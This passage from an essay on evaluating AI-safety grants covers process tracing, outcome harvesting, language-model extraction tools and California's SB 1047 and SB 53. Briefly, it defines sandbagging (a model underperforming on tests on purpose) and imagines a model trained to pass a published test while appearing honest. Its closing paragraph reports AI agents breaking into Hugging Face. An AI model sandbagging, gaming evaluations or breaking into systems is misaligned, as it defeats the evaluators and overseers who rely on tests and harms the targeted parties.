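The statement may be weaker than that. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that the delegation conceded the campaign's work had been useful input into the government's own assessment, so the government might already have been revising its figures. Delegates at an international conference also have reasons to be polite. Suppose they were 40% likely to make the statement if the report had caused the revision and 5% likely otherwise. The statement would then raise an evaluator's probability that the report caused the revision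 from, say, 30% to 77%. If politeness made them 20% likely to say it even when the report wasn't the cause, the probability would rise only to 46%. An evaluator should also treat the quotation and the news report as one piece of evidence, since both describe what the delegation said in Geneva.

Better membership figures were a much smaller result than free health care for everyone. *Influencing Policy and Civic Space* (Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, 2018) gave the Ghana evaluation top marks for quality but rated the campaign "somewhat unsuccessful" at changing policy. A funder can easily overlook how little changed when there is strong evidence that a grantee influenced something.

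*Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) reworked the Ghana case to demonstrate a more formal method called Contribution Tracing, which gives evaluators explicit criteria for collecting evidence and measuring their confidence as probabilities. Befani and Stedman-Bryce argue that this makes findings more transparent and reduces confirmation bias. It does make findings more transparent, because readers who disagree with a probability can substitute their own. The effect on bias is less certain because the case reused evidence already collected and the original evaluator was a co-author, so it couldn't show whether the method would have led a biased evaluator to a different answer. A better test would give the same documents to two groups of evaluators and ask only one group to assign probabilities.

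### Oxfam's other evaluations

The Ghana study was one of Oxfam's effectiveness reviews, which cover projects chosen at random from those that are ending or well advanced. Under *Process Tracing*, Oxfam's draft protocol for its campaign reviews, the evaluator agrees on up to three outcomes with the people involved, checks whether each one occurred, and writes a detailed "causal story" for each rival explanation. The evaluator then tests these stories and scores how much the project contributed. One example of a "signature", meaning evidence that points to one cause, is text copied from campaign materials into an official policy.

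Shephard and colleagues compared 24 of these reviews, not all of which used process tracing. The campaigns changed policy in 8 of 15 cases, and gave citizens and local groups more opportunity to influence decisions in 15 of 22. Because the projects were chosen at random, these figures are more informative than a list of successes. But with only 15 policy cases, the true success rate for changing policy could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The people involved in each project also helped choose the outcomes, and may have preferred ones that had gone well.

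Deciding what counts as success was also difficult. Two of the reviewers independently classified each case's results and tactics from the same reports. They at first agreed on only 61% of the classifications and settled the rest by discussion. One project in England illustrates the difficulty. It had clearly helped to persuade Leeds City Council to include gender and ethnicity in its neighbourhood statistics. The evidence that it had changed how centres treated refugee women was weak, and it may or may not have influenced two national parties' platforms. Shephard and colleagues combined all three into one "somewhat successful" rating. A funder would learn more from a separate level of confidence for each.

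When a policy changes after an election, a rival explanation to a campaign's influence is that the winning party had already planned the change. Before Zambia's 2011 elections, a coalition pressed for the government to spend at least 15% of its budget on health and to stop charging patients at public clinics in towns. Oxfam had an evaluator use process tracing to assess the campaign, and Shephard and colleagues rated it "somewhat successful" at changing policy. In such cases, evaluators can test the rival explanation by comparing the winning party's earlier manifestos and speeches with the campaign's first demands.

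### Tracing the influence of research

Raimondo considers process tracing well suited to evaluating research, whose effects on policy are hard to count or test with an experiment. One early study used it to examine whether the Hunger and Nutrition Commitment Index, which rates governments' efforts against hunger, had changed policy in Tanzania. The study was still under way when Punton and Welle described it in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (2015). In Uganda, the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) used the Bayesian version of the method to study influence on policy. Befani (2016) reports that it allowed the team to state its confidence in each claim in a way others could check.

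An AI safety funder could use the same approach to assess whether a company got its testing method from a grantee. That claim would fail a hoop test if the company's engineers had finished their own version before the grantee published. The grantee's unusual variable names in the company's code might be a smoking gun.

Process tracing could also help with the few fellowship graduates who go on to do something exceptional. Apollo Research, for example, may owe its existence to the MATS fellowship, to AI Safety Camp or to both. An evaluator could look for dated messages showing when the founders met, when they first discussed an organisation and what made them start it. If they had agreed on a plan before MATS began, the evaluator could not credit MATS with the plan, though it might still have supplied money or confidence.

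### Combining it with contribution analysis

*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) proposes that evaluators use three of the four tests to collect and judge evidence in the last two steps of Mayne's contribution analysis. It leaves out the straw-in-the-wind test, which can neither confirm nor rule out a claim. Contribution analysis helps an evaluator find the weak links in a theory of change, and the tests show what evidence would support or refute those links.

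Their example, including its findings, is hypothetical. A programme trains teachers to support girls' education, and girls' test scores then rise. The evaluator starts with hoop tests for every plausible cause, because these can quickly eliminate some of them. For the training to be a cause, a considerable number of teachers must have attended, and girls must not be complaining widely about their teaching. Another possible cause is the closure of a nearby garment factory. For that to be a cause, the factory must have employed many girls, and they must have gained free time instead of moving to other work. Both explanations pass their hoop tests.

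The evaluator then looks for smoking guns. For the training, this means showing that teachers valued it, changed their lessons accordingly, and made girls more interested in school, and that the girls can explain how. For the factory closure, the evaluator finds that some girls used their free afternoons to study and can describe how it helped. Last, the evaluator examines how the causes fit together. A new lesson on what education could do for girls' futures worked only because the closure had given them time to absorb it, so the training and the closure formed one causal package. A local awareness campaign, by contrast, might have raised scores on its own.

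Befani and Mayne argue that a long and detailed causal chain can be a smoking gun, because its steps are unlikely to all happen by coincidence. Suppose each of five steps is 80% likely if the training worked and 50% likely if it didn't. If the steps are independent, the whole chain is 33% likely in the first case and 3% in the second, for a likelihood ratio of about 10. But the steps in a real programme are often related. If one school in five has a head teacher who would have brought about all five steps anyway, the chain is at least 20% likely without the training, and the ratio falls below 2. Before relying on a long chain, an evaluator should look for a single rival explanation that could account for every step.

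The example shows that the two methods can be used together, but not that doing so gives more accurate answers than using either one alone. Evaluators do mix them in practice. Oxfam (2022) used process tracing with contribution analysis and outcome harvesting to study its campaigning in East Africa and neighbouring countries.

### Where the probabilities come from

Critics can fairly object that the numbers look invented. The final probability of 46% falls to 2% if all three assumptions about the memo are changed in the unfavourable direction, and rises to 95% if all three are changed in the favourable direction. Readers given only the 46% figure would not see this range.

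Bennett offers several ways to choose a starting probability. One is to give every explanation the same probability, but the result then depends on how the evaluator divides the rival explanations. With three explanations, the claim starts at 33%, and splitting one rival into two lowers it to 25% without any new evidence. Past cases are a better guide if there are any. Otherwise, the evaluator can ask several people to estimate the probabilities separately and report whether the conclusion holds across the full range of their estimates. Judging how many times more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another is often easier than estimating each probability.

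The full calculation becomes very long when there are many explanations and a lot of evidence, and even the specialists who developed formal Bayesian process tracing advise against using it for all the evidence. Bennett recommends it for the few strongest pieces. He thinks the formal version shows "promise, but not yet proof" of improving evaluations. Its most practical benefit may be showing where people disagree. If a funder thinks matching text is 2% likely by chance and a sceptic thinks it is 30%, they can settle much of the argument by checking how often unrelated memos match this committee's laws.

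### Private meetings and interested witnesses

Many important conversations about laws happen in private, so a failed search counts heavily against a claim only if the evaluator could have found the evidence. Suppose a drafter who used the memo would have emailed it to a colleague 80% of the time, and one who didn't use it would have done so 5% of the time. If an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the drafter used the memo, reads all the emails and finds nothing, they should lower that probability to 8%. If they find nothing but had only a one-in-four chance of seeing any such email, they should lower it to 26%.

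Campaigners may also want to keep evaluators away from the people the campaign is trying to influence. Oxfam's protocol gives the campaign priority over interviews that might damage it, but requires the evaluator to explain who was left out and how much that weakens the findings. A policy group's funder could reduce this problem by waiting until after the vote to interview officials.

Testimony that serves the speaker's interest is weak evidence, and Befani and Mayne use Bayes' rule to explain why. A policy group might be 95% likely to say that its memo was decisive if that were true, and 80% likely to say so if it were false. Its claim would raise the evaluator's confidence from 30% to only 34%. A statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence. The group might be 5% likely to say that its memo made no difference if the memo was decisive, and 20% likely if it wasn't. That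 statement would lower the evaluator's confidence from 30% to 10%. Officials have interests too, and may play down outside help to protect their reputation or exaggerate it to please an ally.

### Cases chosen because they succeeded

An evaluator who studies only the clause that matched the memo can misjudge the whole grant. Suppose the policy group sent lawmakers 50 proposals and five appeared in laws. If 10% of such proposals would appear in a law by coincidence, a group with no influence would also expect five matches. A starting probability of 30% that the group caused any one match would then be far too high. Before assessing the best case, the evaluator should ask for the full list of proposals, including the failures.

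Even a fair and careful study of one case provides little evidence about others. The World Bank used process tracing in the Dominican Republic to find out how involving citizens could improve health and education services for poor households. The evaluators could recommend how staff should run meetings and who should lead them, but they needed comparisons with other places before applying the lessons to the whole programme.

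### Influence and necessity

Process tracing can show that a grantee influenced a decision without showing that the decision depended on the grantee. In Bolivia, the nonprofit Fundación Jubileo helped the city of La Paz pass a law that let citizens check how the city spent public money. The city actively supported the law, and the country had recently adopted a new constitution and was promoting citizens' participation in government, so La Paz might well have passed a similar law later, or a weaker one, without Jubileo. The evaluation nevertheless included a claim that the law would not have passed without Jubileo. Shephard and colleagues gave this evaluation only two out of four for quality.

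IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* states that the method can explain how a cause produced a result but cannot estimate the net effect. To measure the size of a grant's effect, a funder therefore needs a separate estimate of what would have happened without the grant.

The evaluator is 46% confident that the drafter used the memo. Suppose that, if the drafter did use it, there was a 30% chance that the law would have had no such clause without the memo. The probability that the law has the clause because of the grant is then 0.46 × 0.30, or about 14%. If the editing history later proved that the text came from the memo, the 46% would rise to nearly 100%, but the probability that the clause was due to the grant would still be only about 30%. To refine the 30% estimate, the evaluator would have to find out what other material the drafter had, whether other groups had proposed the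 same rule, and whether a majority of the committee already wanted one.

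## Starting from observed changes with outcome harvesting

Process tracing needs a known outcome, but a funder with dozens of grantees may not know what has changed. In outcome harvesting, evaluators record changes in what people and institutions do, planned or not, and then work backwards to find out whether a grantee contributed.

### Why the order is reversed

The evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau developed outcome harvesting with colleagues in the 2000s. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) argues that comparing results with a plan works badly when nobody can predict which activities will succeed. One early user was the Global Partnership for the Prevention of Armed Conflict (GPPAC), a network of more than 200 organisations. Its plan for 2007 to 2010 had 21 targets, 85 worldwide activities and hundreds of regional ones. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau, Kosterink and Scheers)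 reports that the network's circumstances changed so fast that its plans stopped being useful within months. AI safety grantees change direction too, as Redwood Research did before it developed AI control.

Outcome harvesting counts only changes in behaviour, relationships, policies or practices as outcomes. If officials leave a workshop more worried about AI, that isn't an outcome until they act differently. This helps when the final goal is to prevent something. GPPAC (2018) describes tracking the behaviour of key institutions as a way to make progress in conflict prevention more visible. An AI safety funder can do the same, but still needs a theory of change to connect changes in behaviour to lower risk.

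### The six steps

In an invented example, a funder gives $12 million to 20 organisations from 2027 to 2029 to improve how governments test AI models.

The first step is to design the harvest, which means the funder and the evaluators agree on who will use the findings, for which decision, and how much detail those users need. This funder must decide in early 2030 which grants to renew, so it asks which kinds of work changed how governments test models.

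In the second step, the evaluators read the grantees' reports and other documents and draft short descriptions of 90 possible outcomes. In the third, they send the drafts to the grantees with questions, such as who exactly made the change and in which month. The grantees correct the drafts and add outcomes missing from the documents. Many drafts turn out to describe only the grantees' own activities, and after several rounds 60 outcomes remain.

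The fourth step is substantiation, in which the evaluators check outcomes with informed people who are independent of the grantee.

In the fifth step, evaluators sort the outcomes and look for patterns. Suppose 11 of the 14 government institutes that changed their tests had first hosted a grantee's researcher for a month or more. Lending researchers to governments then looks promising, although institutes that already wanted better tests may also have been more willing to host someone.

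The last step is to help the funder use the findings. Wilson-Grau and Britt think evaluators should suggest points for discussion but can rarely recommend what to do, because a funder also has to consider politics and finances that evaluators can't see. That is sensible, but this funder should still ask the evaluators which renewals the evidence supports.

### A bad outcome statement and a good one

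One of the 20 grantees works on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test and so seems less capable than it is. The table shows what the grantee first reported and what it wrote after the evaluators questioned it. Norland is an invented country.

| Part | Bad: reports only an output | Good: reports an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed | "Government testers" | The model-testing team at Norland's AI institute |
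| What changed | They attended three workshops | The team now tests every model for sandbagging before reporting on it, which it never did before |
| When and where | 2028 | Since 3 March 2029, at the institute's laboratory |
| Why it matters | The workshops were popular | Ministries rely on the team's reports when buying models, and a sandbagging model could have passed the old tests |
| How the grantee contributed | "We wrote a guide and ran workshops" | It published the test in June 2028, trained two of the team's five members in September and helped them adapt it |
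| Evidence | 120 people signed up | The old and new testing manuals, two reports with results from the test, and the attendance list |

The good statement is specific enough for a stranger to check, though its evidence is uneven. The manuals show that the team changed its practice, but the attendance list shows only that two people came to a workshop.

### Substantiation

On Wilson-Grau and Britt's sample form, an informed outsider records separately how far they agree with the description of the change and with the account of the grantee's influence. For each, they choose "fully agree", "partially agree" or "disagree", and they can add comments.

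Suppose the head of Norland's testing team fully agrees about the change but only partly agrees about the grantee's influence on it. The team had already decided to test for sandbagging after reading an AI company's report, and it chose the grantee's test because that test was ready to use. The evaluators should keep the outcome but rewrite the contribution to say that the grantee supplied a test the team already wanted.

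"Partially agree" could also reflect a much smaller or much more serious disagreement. If the team started in April instead of March, the evaluators only need to correct the date. If the team tried the grantee's test, found it unreliable and wrote its own, the change is real but the grantee loses most of its claim to have contributed to it. Comments are optional on the sample form, but the answer is hard to interpret without them, so evaluators should follow up whenever someone leaves them blank.

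Wilson-Grau and Britt set no minimum number of outcomes to check, because the number depends on how much credibility the users need. Genowefa Blundo Canto, an evaluator at the French agricultural research institute CIRAD, writes in a chapter of Revillard's *Policy Evaluation* that a lighter check, or none, may be enough for internal learning. She thinks checking matters for accountability or a final assessment, which would include deciding whether to renew grants.

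Suppose the evaluators check 20 of the 60 outcomes, chosen at random. The outsiders fully agree with 12, partly agree with 5 and disagree with 3. After reading the comments, the evaluators correct and keep 3 of the 5 and drop the other 2. That leaves 15 of 20, which suggests that about 45 of the 60 would pass the same check, though the true number could be anywhere from about 33 to 53. Counting every partial agreement as a success would have raised the estimate to 51, and counting none would have lowered it to 36. The funder should also have the evaluators check any outcome outside the sample that could decide a renewal.

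Grantees often suggest whom to ask. As in contribution analysis, the evaluators should therefore find some people on their own, for example from the institute's published staff list.

### What harvests have found

GPPAC's use of outcome harvesting is one of the best documented. For a review in 2009, the evaluators asked each region or working group for up to five outcomes that it considered most important. Each region reported between 1 and 11, and the total was 68. The review took twice as long as planned because members had more urgent work. The evaluators confirmed some outcomes with outsiders, but for the rest, GPPAC decided that naming a source was enough. After the review, GPPAC set up a steering committee for its programmes and decided to give its regions more support.

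For a second evaluation, in 2012, two outside consultants drafted about 250 outcomes from 51 reports and ended up with 208. They planned to check a random sample with independent people but dropped this after consulting GPPAC. Instead, the staff who had worked on the outcomes cross-checked 177 of the 208. Because of their involvement, they could catch a wrong date but might all overestimate the network's influence. Both consultants had also helped build GPPAC's monitoring system. The network's steering group considered this conflict of interest and decided that the consultants' knowledge of GPPAC mattered more.

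The 2012 harvest was useful partly because its gaps led GPPAC to change its plans. GPPAC had wanted to influence businesses, but the evaluators found no outcomes involving them, and the network stopped treating businesses as a priority. The evaluators also couldn't tell whether GPPAC's theory of change was correct, so the network decided to write a separate one for each priority.

Wilson-Grau and colleagues interpret the rise from 68 outcomes to 208 as a sign that members had become better both at influencing others and at reporting it. The figures are weak evidence that members' influence grew, because the two reviews collected outcomes differently. The 2009 review covered three years and asked each group for no more than five outcomes, while the second covered six years and asked for every significant one. The total would probably have risen even without any growth in the network's influence.

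Funders have also used the method on larger portfolios. Three evaluators gathered 653 outcomes from 61 grantees of a UN fund to end violence against women, and described each in a sentence or two. A harvest for the Dutch aid organisation Oxfam Novib was much more detailed and filled 400 pages. Wilson-Grau and Britt report that it contained nearly 200 outcomes, while *Evaluation reports*, a list on the Outcome Harvesting website, gives the total as over 300.

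In a harvest for a global network of disaster-reduction groups, the evaluators collected 180 outcomes that were too vague to meet the method's standard and 21 that met it. They developed six themes from the 21 into longer stories and checked those with more independent sources. A funder who saw only the figure of 180 would have greatly overestimated how much solid evidence there was.

The World Bank tried outcome harvesting in ten projects from 2012, including waste management in Bosnia and medicine procurement in East Africa. Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *World Bank* (2014) describes the aim as helping teams learn from projects that were still running. The pilots averaged 30 outcomes each. The Bank then turned the tools into a field guide for its staff, which suggests 20 to 30 outcomes for a programme of two or three years and recommends substantiating the key ones.

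Research programmes can use outcome harvesting to find unplanned uses of their work. Blundo Canto and her colleagues studied how weather and climate forecasts for farmers in Senegal had grown from pilot research projects into a national service. They held a workshop with 16 people involved in that expansion, then interviewed 44 informants to check and refine the outcomes. They found that fisheries, energy and water managers were also using the forecasts. The informants were independent of the weather agency that led the work, but some had attended the workshop, so they were partly checking their own account. The researchers presented the results at three more workshops, where participants discussed problems such as the demand for more detailed forecasts.

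These accounts show that organisations can learn from a harvest and change their plans. They contain much less evidence that funders reallocated money because of a harvest. Most of the accounts come from people who developed the method or carried out the evaluation.

Harvests can also take a lot of staff time. Changing the Way We Care (2025), a programme to reform care for children that the MacArthur Foundation helped fund, credits 13 monitoring staff, as well as outside consultants, who recorded more than 450 changes in behaviour.

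### Failures and harms that go unreported

GPPAC's members tended to report their most recent and most memorable outcomes. Collecting outcomes every six months would reduce this problem. Members also hesitated to say they had influenced an organisation they were working with, in case they seemed to claim credit for its decisions. A harvest can therefore understate a grantee's influence as well as exaggerate it.

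Some grantees may be missing altogether. Oxfam Novib's programme had 38 grantees, but the harvest gathered outcomes from only 30. Using the lower total of 200 outcomes, those 30 averaged 6.7 each. If the other eight achieved nothing, the average across all 38 is 5.3.

Harms are the most serious omission. Wilson-Grau and Britt warn that grantees are less likely to remember, record and report them. They suggest telling grantees that a list of only good outcomes suggests either that the claims aren't credible or that the grantee is taking too few risks. This may encourage honesty, but a grantee could comply by reporting one trivial failure. The World Bank also asks staff to report expected outcomes that did not occur, which a funder can check against the grant application.

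The evaluators would start searching for harm before they contact any grantee. For the sandbagging test, one plausible harm is that an AI company trains its model to pass the published test, so the model looks honest without being any safer. The evaluators would ask engineers at AI companies, rival research groups and former employees whether they had seen this happen. The evaluators should describe any harm as precisely as they would a success, with names, dates and evidence.

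Evaluators can also start from what the grantees did. Suppose the 20 grantees ran 200 activities and linked their 60 outcomes to 45 of those activities. The evaluators choose 20 of the remaining 155 activities at random and ask the people involved what happened afterwards. If 2 of the sampled activities had harmful results, the best estimate is that about 15 of the 155 did, though with a sample this small the true number could be much higher or lower.

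Grantees will report more if they don't lose funding for being honest. The funder could promise not to hold a harm against a grantee who reports it promptly and helps correct it.

### Why outcomes can't be added up

The Ford Foundation spent $54 million on a human rights programme whose evaluators recorded 1,250 outcomes, or about $43,000 each. The UN fund's $48 million portfolio yielded 653 outcomes, or about $74,000 each. The lower figure doesn't show that Ford got better value, because one outcome might be a new national law and another a single meeting. Evaluators can also divide the same change in different ways. If Norland's team tests for sandbagging, rewrites its manual and trains two neighbouring institutes, that could be one outcome or four.

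Wilson-Grau and Britt describe an organisation that wanted to know which of its programmes were cost-effective before deciding its funding for the next three years. The evaluator had listed each outcome under the main programme responsible, so the gender equity programme, which was designed to support the others, had few outcomes listed. The evaluator didn't know the organisation well enough to judge cost-effectiveness and left that question to its managers.

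A funder can make a fairer comparison by asking independent experts to rate the importance of each outcome without knowing which grantee claimed it. In the invented portfolio, one grantee might have ten outcomes rated 1 and another might have one outcome rated 50. The ratings would still be opinions, and experts who disagree about AI strategy will disagree about the ratings too.

### What would have happened anyway

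A grantee's contribution can be small, indirect or unintended and still count. This makes sense when many groups work together, but it means a grantee can have a long list of real outcomes that would all have happened without it. Blundo Canto states that the method cannot measure impact.

The simplest remedy is to add a third question to the substantiation form, asking what the person would have done without the grantee. If the head of Norland's team would have found another test four months later, the grant brought better testing forward by four months.

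Evaluators can also look for the same change where the grantee wasn't involved. Suppose five of the eight government institutes the grantee worked with (63%) began testing for sandbagging, and so did six of ten other institutes (60%). The grantee's workshops and advice probably made little difference, unless it had chosen unusually reluctant institutes. Its published test may still have helped all 18. For the one or two outcomes that matter most to a renewal, evaluators can use process tracing to test the grantee's claim more closely.

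### Using language models

Language models could do some of the reading. Capacity4dev, an EU platform for people who work in development, describes tools for this built by Goele Scheers, who helped develop outcome harvesting. They can help find possible outcomes in documents, improve draft statements and sort the results. Scheers warns that models can produce false information and misinterpret politics or culture, and thinks people should still do the interviews and interpretation. The account gives no error rates, and there does not appear to be a published test of language models on a complete harvest.

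Tests on similar tasks suggest that the instructions matter a great deal. In *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, Zhang and Oussalah (2026) asked models to find links between cash aid and its results in humanitarian reports. Experts had marked an average of 2.2 such links per report across 100 reports. With a general prompt, three commercial models returned between 7 and 14 links per report, many of them about other kinds of aid. Zhang and Oussalah then told the models to consider only cash aid and to quote the passage supporting each link.

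The models' F1 scores for identifying outcomes rose from 50–67% to 88–92%. F1 combines the share of listed outcomes that are correct with the share of correct outcomes that the model finds. If the two kinds of error are about equal, a score of 90% means the model misses one outcome in ten and one in ten of those it lists is wrong.

Models seem to be better at finding facts than at classifying them. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), the best model's answers matched a human coder's on 93% of explicitly stated facts, but only 80% of items it had to sort into categories. The test covered just eight sources. People also disagree about categories, as the two reviewers of Oxfam's campaigns did.

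Missed evidence can be a much bigger problem. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a human reviewer found 206 relevant excerpts, while a language model found 26 with one set of instructions and 47 with another. Error rates may now be lower, since most of the models Zhang and Oussalah tested date from 2024 and current ones are much stronger.

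Organisations can process confidential reports on their own computers instead of sending them to an outside company. Zhang and Oussalah trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run this way, on the output of the best commercial model. Llama scored 94% overall, compared with 91% for the commercial model.

Reading reports more accurately won't correct bias in the reports themselves. When Zhang and Oussalah applied their system to all 8,029 reports, the evidence on food came out 91% positive after weighting. They caution that this figure measures what the reports contain, and that the organisations writing them have their own incentives. A model that reads only grantees' reports will likewise miss whatever the grantees left out.

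An evaluator can measure how much a model misses by reading some of the documents without its help. For example, if the evaluator finds 40 outcomes in 20 randomly chosen reports and the model found 32 of them, the model is probably missing about a fifth of the outcomes in the other reports.

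## Judging advocacy grants

Outcome harvesting can give a funder a list of laws and policies that its grantees say they influenced. Those claims are harder to judge than claims about research or training, partly because advocates have opponents who adapt. Members of the US Congress used to take a flood of phone calls as a sign of public support, but organizing such calls became nearly useless once every campaign did it.

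A single decision can also undo years of work. In 2024 both houses of California's legislature passed an AI safety bill by large margins, and the governor vetoed it. Other advocates try to prevent a change. A group that defends a government safety institute from closure succeeds if the institute stays open, but it might have stayed open without the group's help. Advocates may also mislead an evaluator by exaggerating their influence to a funder, or by hiding it when a politician wants the credit or when opponents could use the connection against a bill.

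### Judging the advocates

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, who study American politics, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that funders should mostly evaluate advocates rather than particular campaigns. They compared two American campaigns that both had years of work, plenty of money and business allies behind them. Health care reform became law in 2010, while a bill to limit carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might have been mainly luck, in which case one win or loss is weak evidence of how good a campaign was.

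"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, favors judging a group by whether it notices political changes early, drops tactics that have stopped working, and has the trust of policymakers. It recommends that funders judge this over many years and across all their grants. It also says grant officers should be close enough to politics to judge for themselves, like the staff of conservative foundations who spent much of their time reading their grantees' work.

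The obvious objection is that this rewards reputation. Teles and Schmitt admit that groups competing for money may judge one another too harshly, and that friends are likely to be too generous. They still think insiders form reasonably accurate opinions of one another, but they offer no test of this. Levine, a sympathetic reader, called their article "largely free of data and citations" in *How to evaluate advocacy*.

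Luck can create a reputation too. Suppose 20 equally skilled groups each have a 10% chance of a major win in any year. After five years, one or two of them will probably have won at least twice. A funder who backs those groups for their record would be paying for luck, and a new group would have no record.

Three staff of the Walton Family Foundation replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders can measure advocacy. They ask each grantee to state in advance who will do what, by when, how much will change and how anyone will know. Their main example is a report on teacher evaluation that they had helped to fund. The US education secretary cited the report in a speech, and they call this citation "clear and objective evidence" of impact. It is clear evidence that the secretary's office knew about the report, but not that the report changed a decision. For a later report, the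 foundation counted press coverage and downloads. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview with both political scientists, Teles gives downloads as an example of "vanity metrics".

A funder could test an advocacy group's political judgement directly by asking for forecasts. Before each of ten committee votes, the group would write down the probability that the bill passes, and the funder would later compare the group's Brier score with that of a journalist who covers the legislature. The funder could also ask officials which groups they take seriously, and ask the group's opponents too, because they have little reason to flatter it. The funder would choose whom to ask without the group's help.

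### Signs of influence

Most advocacy grants end before anyone can see their final effect, so evaluators rely on earlier signs. The table lists these signs from weakest to strongest.

| Sign | How it can mislead | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Access: officials meet the group | Politicians also meet people they intend to ignore | Who asked for the meeting, and whether a second one followed |
| Requests for advice | The official may want support for a decision already made | Whether the advice changed the plan |
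| Wording adopted | Others may have proposed the same words, or the clause may do nothing | Dated drafts, and what the clause requires |
| Votes changed | Legislators may have switched because of a party deal, or the bill may have had enough votes anyway | Their earlier public positions, and the margin |
| Rules enforced | Companies may already have been doing what the rule requires | What companies changed, and when |

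Several strong signs that a grant contributed to a policy can still leave doubt about how much it contributed. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes a success from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded work on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter presented the resulting report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed to help draft what became a major law on dismantling those weapons. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on senators.

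The evidence of the report's influence is access, a request for help and a senator's testimony. But a book Carter co-wrote acknowledges that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The report may have won over other senators, or improved the law and sped up its passage, without being the reason the law existed.

### California's AI safety laws

California's second attempt at an AI safety law succeeded exactly a year after the first failed. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, sponsored it.

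Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported SB 1047, while Meta, OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by over three to one, according to an official tally in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and appointed a group of experts to recommend a different approach.

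Wiener's second bill, SB 53, at first covered whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. In July 2025, after the experts reported, he added transparency rules. Legislators narrowed the bill in September, the Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state.

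The best public record is *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It names Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. It lists 56 supporters, though Encode seems to appear three times, and nine groups that opposed the bill or wanted changes. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counts Meta and OpenAI among the largest opponents, but neither is on the committee's list, so an evaluator who relied on that list alone would miss them.

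The money behind the advocacy is harder to trace. GovTech mentions millions of dollars from the technology industry for political committees that support friendly candidates, but that doesn't show how much anyone spent on SB 53. On the other side, Redwood Research and Apart Research, which have both received AI safety grants, registered their support, but doing so requires almost no spending. An evaluator would need lobbying disclosures and the terms of each grant.

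Accounts differ on who shaped SB 53. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls the law the end of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy" led by Wiener and the three sponsors. Encode AI (2025) said in July that the new transparency rules would put the experts' recommendations into law, which gives the experts much of the credit for the content. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

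All three accounts could be partly true, because different parts of the law have different histories.

| Part of SB 53 | What public records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| CalCompute and whistleblower protection | Both were in SB 1047 and in SB 53 before the July changes | Whether Wiener would have pursued them without the sponsors |
| Transparency and incident reports | Wiener added them after the experts recommended such measures | Who drafted the text, and how much came from SB 1047 |
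| No outside audits, and a maximum fine of $1 million instead of $10 million | Legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns" | Which opponents asked for each change |

The official explanation is strong evidence that opponents influenced the September changes, but the opponents didn't get everything they wanted. Legislators raised the annual revenue threshold for the strictest rules from $100 million to $500 million. Three large trade groups objected to any test based on a company's size, so that change probably came from someone else.

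The motives for the veto are also in dispute. Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and lacked a basis in evidence. The first reason is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models. The second is more consistent with his actions, since he then commissioned an expert report. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, blames wealthy donors close to Newsom. CSET's *Governor Newsom vetoes sweeping AI regulation SB 1047* mentions observers who thought lobbying was a key factor, but neither account settles the question.

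California might have passed a law like SB 53 without the advocates. Newsom wrote in his SB 1047 veto message that the state must adopt safety protocols. Leading companies already published similar policies, as Anthropic pointed out in its letter supporting SB 53. New York's legislature had passed a comparable bill. But these explanations aren't fully independent of the campaign. Newsom appointed the experts after the veto, so their report might not exist without SB 1047.

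An evaluator trying to separate the accounts would start by comparing dated drafts of the July changes with the sponsors' proposals, the experts' report and company policies. The evaluator could also ask Wiener's staff whether he would have tried again without the sponsors, and Newsom's staff whether they had planned their own law before SB 1047 reached him. If Newsom's staff had planned one, the case for crediting the advocates would be much weaker. The available records support the claim that SB 1047 helped to shape SB 53, but they don't show how long California would otherwise have waited or which sponsor mattered.

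The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the final bill, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The September changes may have created this gap, because they limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

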